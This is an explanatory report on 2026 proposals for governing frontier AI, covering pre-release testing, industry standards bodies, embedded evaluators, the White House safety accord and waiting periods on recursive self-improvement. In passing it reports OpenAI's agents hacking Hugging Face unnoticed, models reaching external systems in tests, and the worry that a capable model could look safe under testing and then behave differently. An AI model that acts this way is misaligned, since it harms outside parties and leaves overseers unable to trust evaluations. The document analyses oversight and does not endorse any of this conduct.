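| Models covered | The most capable, with no figure given | Over 10^25 operations, from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Those that reach set benchmark scores |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Cyberattacks, biological threats, other high-risk areas, deception by the model |
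| Who tests | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator, possibly a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who sets the standards | CAISI, working with developers | Developers write their own frameworks; the government sets standards for evaluators | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers |
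| Who can block a release | Nobody | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Protection against political abuse | No blocking power to abuse | Court enforcement, limited grounds, equal treatment of similar models | Independent experts on the board |
| State laws | Overridden on frontier risks | Overridden only by federal rules at least as strict as the proposal's strongest measures | Not addressed |

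Anthropic wrote the most detailed protections against political abuse. In its strictest option, the agency would have to sue to impose a penalty. In an emergency, the agency could issue an order before going to court, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Such protections also limit a well-meaning agency. One proposed safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a lenient evaluator passed a dangerous model and the agency's experts disagreed, they could intervene only by showing that the evaluator was biased or unqualified, or had too little time or access. Hassabis relies more on distance from the government. He told Axios that independent members should be a majority on the board, but he did not describe how a company could appeal a decision.

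### A model that fails a biological test

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly AI revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. The model's benchmark scores also put it in Hassabis's frontier class, and the company plans to release it on June 30. On June 9, outside testers find that, even with its safeguards on, the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus.

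Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI might recommend a stronger filter for questions about viruses. The developer could add the filter, or release the model unchanged on June 30 and publish its reasons for disagreeing. The plan would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier models, but that ban would not clearly apply to this model because it has been evaluated. If someone later used the model in an attack, victims might be able to sue. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that liability cannot undo a biological catastrophe.

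The result could be worse if CAISI had too many models to evaluate. If developers submitted three models a month and CAISI could finish evaluating only two before the deadline, companies could release twelve models in a year without a finished evaluation. Khan calls this a system whose "failure mode is automatic permission" and suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead. A June draft of a House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire the same experts.

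Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could act on a finding by the independent evaluator. If lawmakers chose the court option, the agency would sue to keep the model off the market, or issue a temporary order if it thought a catastrophe was imminent. If the evaluator reported the problem only after June 30, the agency could still seek a fine and restrictions on the model's use.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer could choose not to submit its model, or release it even if it failed the tests. Once the tests became mandatory, the developer could not offer the model in the United States until it passed, but could still use it internally or offer it abroad.

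OpenAI's plan therefore does the least to change the incentives in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to slow down or race. A company that ignored CAISI's advice would still reach the market first, though it would get bad publicity and might be sued. Anthropic's plan could remove that advantage only if legislators chose a strong version of it, and Hassabis's could do so only if it became mandatory.

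### Airplanes, stockbrokers and licensed testers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft if a fault appears later. Amodei wants the government to have similar power over AI. But an aircraft manufacturer builds many copies of an approved design and needs permission for major changes, whereas an AI developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards within days. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that new surroundings might also change an AI system so much that the original safety tests are no longer relevant.

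Anthropic's proposal covers some of these changes by requiring a new report when a developer releases a materially more capable model or weakens the safeguards. OpenAI's proposal would have the government decide which later versions need another evaluation. Neither proposal can control what happens to a model after people download and retrain it.

Aircraft inspectors also have the advantage of examining a physical object. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that developers train models inside data centers that outsiders can see little of. A wing behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but a sufficiently capable model might appear safe during a test and behave differently later. Hassabis wants testers to look for deception partly for this reason, but a model that deceives well could pass those tests too.

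FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches for market manipulation. Its members' fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A similar industry-funded body for AI could pay enough to hire scarce experts and revise its tests every few months without waiting for Congress.

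FINRA's record is less encouraging. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labeled none, although the consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding fault.

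The conflict of interest could be greater in AI. FINRA collects fees from many brokerages, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If five companies paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the industry's contribution. A company that threatened to withdraw during the voluntary stage would put pressure on the body to be lenient. If investors lose money because FINRA was too lenient, a court can order the broker to repay them, but there is no similar remedy for a pandemic.

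The government could also license private organizations to test models, which Anthropic calls a "regulatory markets" approach. The government would set standards for the testers and inspect them. The testers could specialize and compete to find better methods, but if developers choose and pay them, they may also compete to be the least demanding. Suppose each of five testers has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that could consult all five privately and publish only the best result would have a 67% chance of getting at least one pass.

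To prevent this "evaluator shopping", Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the testers and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. In the example, that would reduce the chance of a wrong pass to 20%. A common fund could also pay the testers, so they would not depend on any one client.

There are too few qualified testers to rely on this system yet. AVERI, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is trying to change that. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has defined four levels of assurance for audits and argues that credible audits need secure access to non-public information. Testers also need to keep some information from developers, because a company that knows the questions could train its model to pass. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

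Khan asks why private testers are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many products to inspect, but with only five developers, the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and without a conflict over who pays. This is a good argument while the number of models remains small. Government testers could also use classified information about weapons more easily, but they would be more exposed to political pressure. The Trump administration removed its original choice to lead CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reported.

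### Open weights and small companies

Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other companies and investors published a letter on July 24 defending models whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that "premature restrictions" could weaken competition or drive innovation overseas. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers can find flaws that a company with a closed model might miss. They also admit that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes as a frontier-level model that anyone can download.

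Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He wanted open and closed models to go through the same tests, with less capable models exempt. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favors defenders, especially in biology.

The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A closed model might pass because its developer runs filters that block dangerous answers, but people who download an open model can remove such filters. If testers consider which safeguards will remain, they should fail an open model that is as capable as a closed model that passes because of its filters. This difference is reasonable because the dangers differ, but it gives open-weight developers grounds to fear mandatory testing even without a ban. Amodei mentions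 new training methods that may make open models safer.

American tests would also do little to stop an attacker from downloading a foreign model. Hassabis's framework could cover models from any country, but its penalty is exclusion from the US market, which would mainly affect law-abiding customers. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement.

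Small companies worry more about cost. Axios notes that large developers already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government. OpenAI wrote that rules should not lock in "today's industry structure", but Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup would reach just as it became able to compete with the leading companies.

The three plans address this by exempting companies below their thresholds. If a small company found a cheap way to train a very capable model, Hassabis's benchmarks would cover the model whatever the company's revenue. Anthropic's financial thresholds would spare the company the cost, but might let it release a dangerous model without outside evaluation. A common fund that paid for evaluations could let the government include small companies without charging them as much as OpenAI or Google.

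### The objection that tests come too late

Testing a model before public release mainly addresses dangers from public use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that AI differs from most products because a company can endanger others just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model, before the company submitted it for testing.

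AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying a release can increase the danger if the company keeps using the model internally. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, six weeks before announcing it. During such a delay, a model's faults could carry over to the successors it helps build, and the public would know less about how far AI had advanced. The post says it would be better for companies to release such models before using them for AI research, or to slow development and internal use as well.

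Delay still has advantages when the danger is misuse. The post accepts that holding back a model that could help make biological weapons would probably reduce the short-term risk, and that early release would let competitors use the model to speed up their own research. Withholding the example's failed model from the public is clearly sensible, but the government would also need to know how the company was protecting and using it in the meantime.

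Two of the plans would provide some of that information. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models that were substantially riskier than those offered to customers, and developers would have to protect their weights. OpenAI's outside assessors would examine internal use and progress toward recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure that progress, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies it would be measuring. Hassabis would encourage strong security but does not propose tests of models kept for internal use. None of the three plans clearly lets the government stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

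### The framework that Washington adopted

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported Hassabis's idea, as did David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. In August, however, the government first adopted the voluntary model-review framework that Trump had ordered in June.

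Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta discussed the framework at the White House on August 4, and those present agreed to it. The administration did not publish the text. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, sources said that it covered state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk, but neither condition had a clear definition. The framework apparently left out open-weight models. Some thought this would spare open-weight developers a burden, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models with government approval.

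The reported framework would go further than the companies' plans in one respect, by limiting employees' access to a model during the review. Outsiders could not check this, and both supporters and opponents of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favors lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

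The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's proposal does too, but the state laws do not.

Voluntary testing still let developers choose who tested their models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had tested Mythos Preview in April. Some in Britain now feared that only the US government would review frontier models, under rules that other countries could not read.

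## The September 2026 call to slow down and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon said they agreed. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, but none of its requirements concerned the pace of development.

### What prompted the call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. Anthropic and Meta also reported tests in which their models had reached external systems.

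OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the events of July 7 to 13. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their analysis in August. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own report for what happened before July 7 and after July 13. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) added that researchers had since found an earlier incident that OpenAI had kept quiet about.

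Employees also spoke out. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that week and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. This estimate is a personal judgment, and outsiders cannot check it. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI.

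### Amodei's three steps

The first step is for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the other developers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

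Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the objection that pre-release tests come too late with an example. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, but the point about timing holds regardless.

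Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator without such backing can publish a bad finding and hope that customers, investors or legislators react. Amodei asked governments to make evaluators mandatory, which would partly meet the objection, but the law would also need to specify what happens when evaluators find something wrong.

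In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei expected some of these steps to be much harder than others and did not insist that they happen in this order.

His forecast that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, is still unresolved. He also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

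Together, the two figures imply a sharp slowdown. Suppose the swarm he described marks the critical level and companies, working at a steady speed, would otherwise reach it in 12 months. They would have to work at half that speed to gain one extra year, or a third to gain two. If only six months remained, they would have to slow to a third of that speed to gain one year, or a fifth to gain two. Amodei may be right that progress "will still seem fast" even then, but a company that slowed that much alone would soon fall behind.

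### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, which he said makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

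This is persuasive for research on the models themselves. Nobody could have studied in 2023 how a group of agents turns to targets it was never given, because no agents could do it yet. But the pause letter also called for shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, none of which required more capable models. Amodei told the Senate that July that the science of testing was in its infancy and needed money. If governments had started then, evaluators with legal powers might have been inside OpenAI when the attack happened. In Amodei's defense, six months would have been too short to build such institutions, and governments could have built them without a pause, so they mainly missed a chance to prepare in 2023.

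A larger problem is that developers can always use the argument to justify waiting. Researchers learn more from stronger models, so a developer can claim every year that slowing down would be more useful later. The ideal time to slow down is just before models become too dangerous to study, but nobody knows when that is. A company that didn't know its agents had attacked another firm may easily miss it.

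Amodei had also changed his mind about whether slowing down was possible. In the essay that Axios previewed in January 2026, he called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for powerful AI is simple and authoritarian countries would keep going. In an earlier interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that a pause was "just not possible". In September he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That depends on how far ahead the democratic countries are, since a two-year delay would erase a one-year lead unless the rival slowed down too.

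### Who agreed and who objected

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting. Musk and Hassabis also supported a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

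Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings "irresponsible" and said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". President Trump dismissed them as hoaxes. Their opposition mattered because Nvidia supplies the industry's chips and Amodei's second step needed the government's help.

Other critics accepted that the danger might be real but distrusted the people describing it. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and expected to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, described the slowdown as a moat around the leading companies. OpenAI postponed its public offering, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

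Some readers of the employees' statement asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own. The two-company example at the start suggests one reason, since a company that slowed down while its rival raced got 7 points instead of 25. This explains why a company would hesitate to slow down alone, but it does not excuse a company from taking less burdensome measures without its rivals, such as giving evaluators access.

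### The standards body and competition law

On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body. The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal for a body like FINRA. Two days earlier Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails and asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

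Gomez's word also describes the legal problem. US antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause, but courts treat different kinds of agreement differently. Suppose that three developers want to reduce the risk from their next models:

- Each may decide on its own to slow down, because a decision made alone is not an agreement.
- All three may ask Congress for a law that slows everyone down, since the law protects joint lobbying.
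- They can probably adopt the same biological safety test. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition, though they may condemn one designed to keep rivals out.
- They would take a serious risk if they agreed that none of them would train a larger model before 2028, because this looks like an agreement to limit output.

Good intentions are little defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

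Altman was right that OpenAI could begin without an exemption, because embedded evaluators and most common tests do not need one. Amodei was also right that some forms of coordination "will require government support". An agreed limit on progress, which is the part of his plan that would slow the industry down, is the form most likely to break the law.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would be dangerous. To agree on a pace, companies would have to discuss how much computing power each has and when it plans to release new models, and they could use that information to divide up the market. A narrow exemption could require officials to attend the meetings and approve any agreement. A law that ordered the slowdown directly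 would need no exemption, and smaller companies such as Cohere could help write it.

### What the White House accord requires

On September 29 the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

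1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
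4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Layers of oversight help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss one problem in five, and their mistakes are independent. Only one problem in 125 would get past all three. But if all three rely on the same activity logs, and the logs leave out one problem in five, at least one in five will get past them all, however careful the auditor is. An auditor who can examine the systems directly is less affected by gaps in the logs.

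The board committee addresses a different failure, in which the company learns of a danger and does nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee could overrule executives who did that, but its members would still be directors of the company that gains from moving quickly.

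The accord falls well short of what Amodei had requested 17 days earlier:

| | Amodei's essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Who learns the results | The public, through the evaluators' own reports | A committee of the company's board |
| Common standards | Companies in democratic countries agree on them | Companies meet regularly to develop them |
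| Pace of development | Limits on unchecked progress | No limit |
| Other countries | Governments seek agreements with rivals | Nothing |
| Enforcement | Governments require evaluators at every frontier developer | No penalty or deadline; laws may follow eventually |

The accord's weakness helps explain who signed it. Huang joined 15 days after calling the warnings irresponsible, and he might have refused a limit on AI progress, which could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. The companies also gave up little. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices and that such safeguards do not always work.

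Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Like the White House promises of 2023, the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text fits both views, since it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense but commits nobody to doing so. In practice, the accord at first worked as Sacks described, because the companies had to meet only standards they would write and check themselves.

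### What the embedded evaluators could see

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, citing Amodei's pledge and the accord. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

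METR had worked under very different terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Under the newer terms, METR saw far more but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

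Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense for a company that wants the race to slow down, but the redactions also protect its trade secrets. They matter more than usual because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on a question it found uncertain. A regulator bound to secrecy could read the evidence and form its own view without helping Anthropic's competitors.

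Even so, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed people in the field and led to calls to regulate recursive self-improvement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with four outside organizations. Apollo Research would put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. METR would examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire would analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

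This was less than the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

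Another restriction concerns what employees tell the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumors and mistaken claims, but readers might learn only that some information is missing.

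Mowshowitz thought the program plausibly met the White House accord but not Altman's promise. If he was right, the accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to cite. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators without enough access, resources or influence over decisions "may not amount to much". Six weeks later, it accepted OpenAI's terms. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said its right to explain the limits of its work was essential. That right lets outsiders judge the program but doesn't give Apollo the power to improve it.

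### A task force and a consumer protection inquiry

The White House also took steps of its own. Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would soon name an "AI czar". On October 4 he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force can coordinate federal agencies but cannot give them powers over AI companies that Congress has not granted.

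The Federal Trade Commission already enforced a consumer law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, before the accord. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

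This law could give voluntary promises some legal force. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company advertised that outside evaluators could see everything its employees see, but hid important systems from them, the commission could argue that the company had deceived its customers, even though no law required it to admit evaluators.

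The law is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has not happened. To call a practice unfair, the commission must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can also punish a company more easily for making a misleading promise than for making no promise, so a cautious company could protect itself by promising less.

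## The November 2026 proposals for legal limits on AI progress

The White House accord signed in September 2026 set no limit on how fast AI could advance. On November 30, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately proposed limits. Amodei outlined a federal law that would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman asked developers to agree on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before each further step.

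### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, quotes and responds to most of the provisions (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

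The law would apply much earlier in a model's life than the state laws do. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test the models. Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei had asked in September.

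Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. None of the three company plans published that summer clearly gave the government power over internal use. Amodei added that officials should follow a "well-defined administrative process", unlike the unexplained order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 in June. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether its models' risk was low or high, so an agency would often have to decide on equally ambiguous evidence.

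The most original part is Amodei's speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wrote that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, and that the danger lies in models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposed the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

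To pace AI progress more generally, Amodei favors blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He would also pause that research as soon as possible, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

Amodei's outline differs sharply from OpenAI's June plan on state laws. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), leaving states free to go further in most areas. Under his outline, complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

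### How much time a waiting period would buy

A company can keep working during the wait by using its previous model. Suppose that building the next generation takes 120 days of research with the old model, and that the new model does research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the company uses the new model from the start and finishes in 80 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half of the work with the old model in 60 days and the other half with the new model in 40. That takes 100 days in total, so the 60-day wait delays the next generation by only 20 days.

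If the wait lasts *w* days and the new model works *s* times as fast as the old one, the delay is *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the old model cannot finish the job during the wait. A new model that tripled the speed of research would raise the delay in the example to 40 days, and one that worked ten times as fast would raise it to 54. The delay is therefore small when each new model is only slightly more useful than the last, and it grows as the improvements get larger. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control.

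Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect over many generations. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the shorter version of his wait would provide about a third of a year.

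Lifland's estimates come from the same project, so they are not independent confirmation. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. He also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

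Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström said the offer's inadequacy left him nearly speechless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumed there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and critical capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

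Anthropic is asking for a law that would make it wait four to six times as long as it will wait if it acts alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, since it loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too.

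The same day, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Because other research continued, Lifland estimates from his modeling that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and these repairs may well matter more than those few days of delay.

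### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for building smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that competition drives progress and countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, but that humanity must keep control of its future. According to Constantin, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they think every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

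Under the proposals, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. For example, if an agent's written reasoning no longer revealed what it was planning, its developer would have to find another reliable way to monitor it before building a more capable agent.

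Altman and Brockman had suggested in 2023 that leading developers might limit how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. They now proposed limiting the level those capabilities reach. This gives safety researchers as long as they need, whereas a yearly limit only slows AI's progress, so AI could still reach a dangerous level before anyone has learned to manage it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
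| Form | A federal law, with some voluntary steps first | Limits shared by developers |
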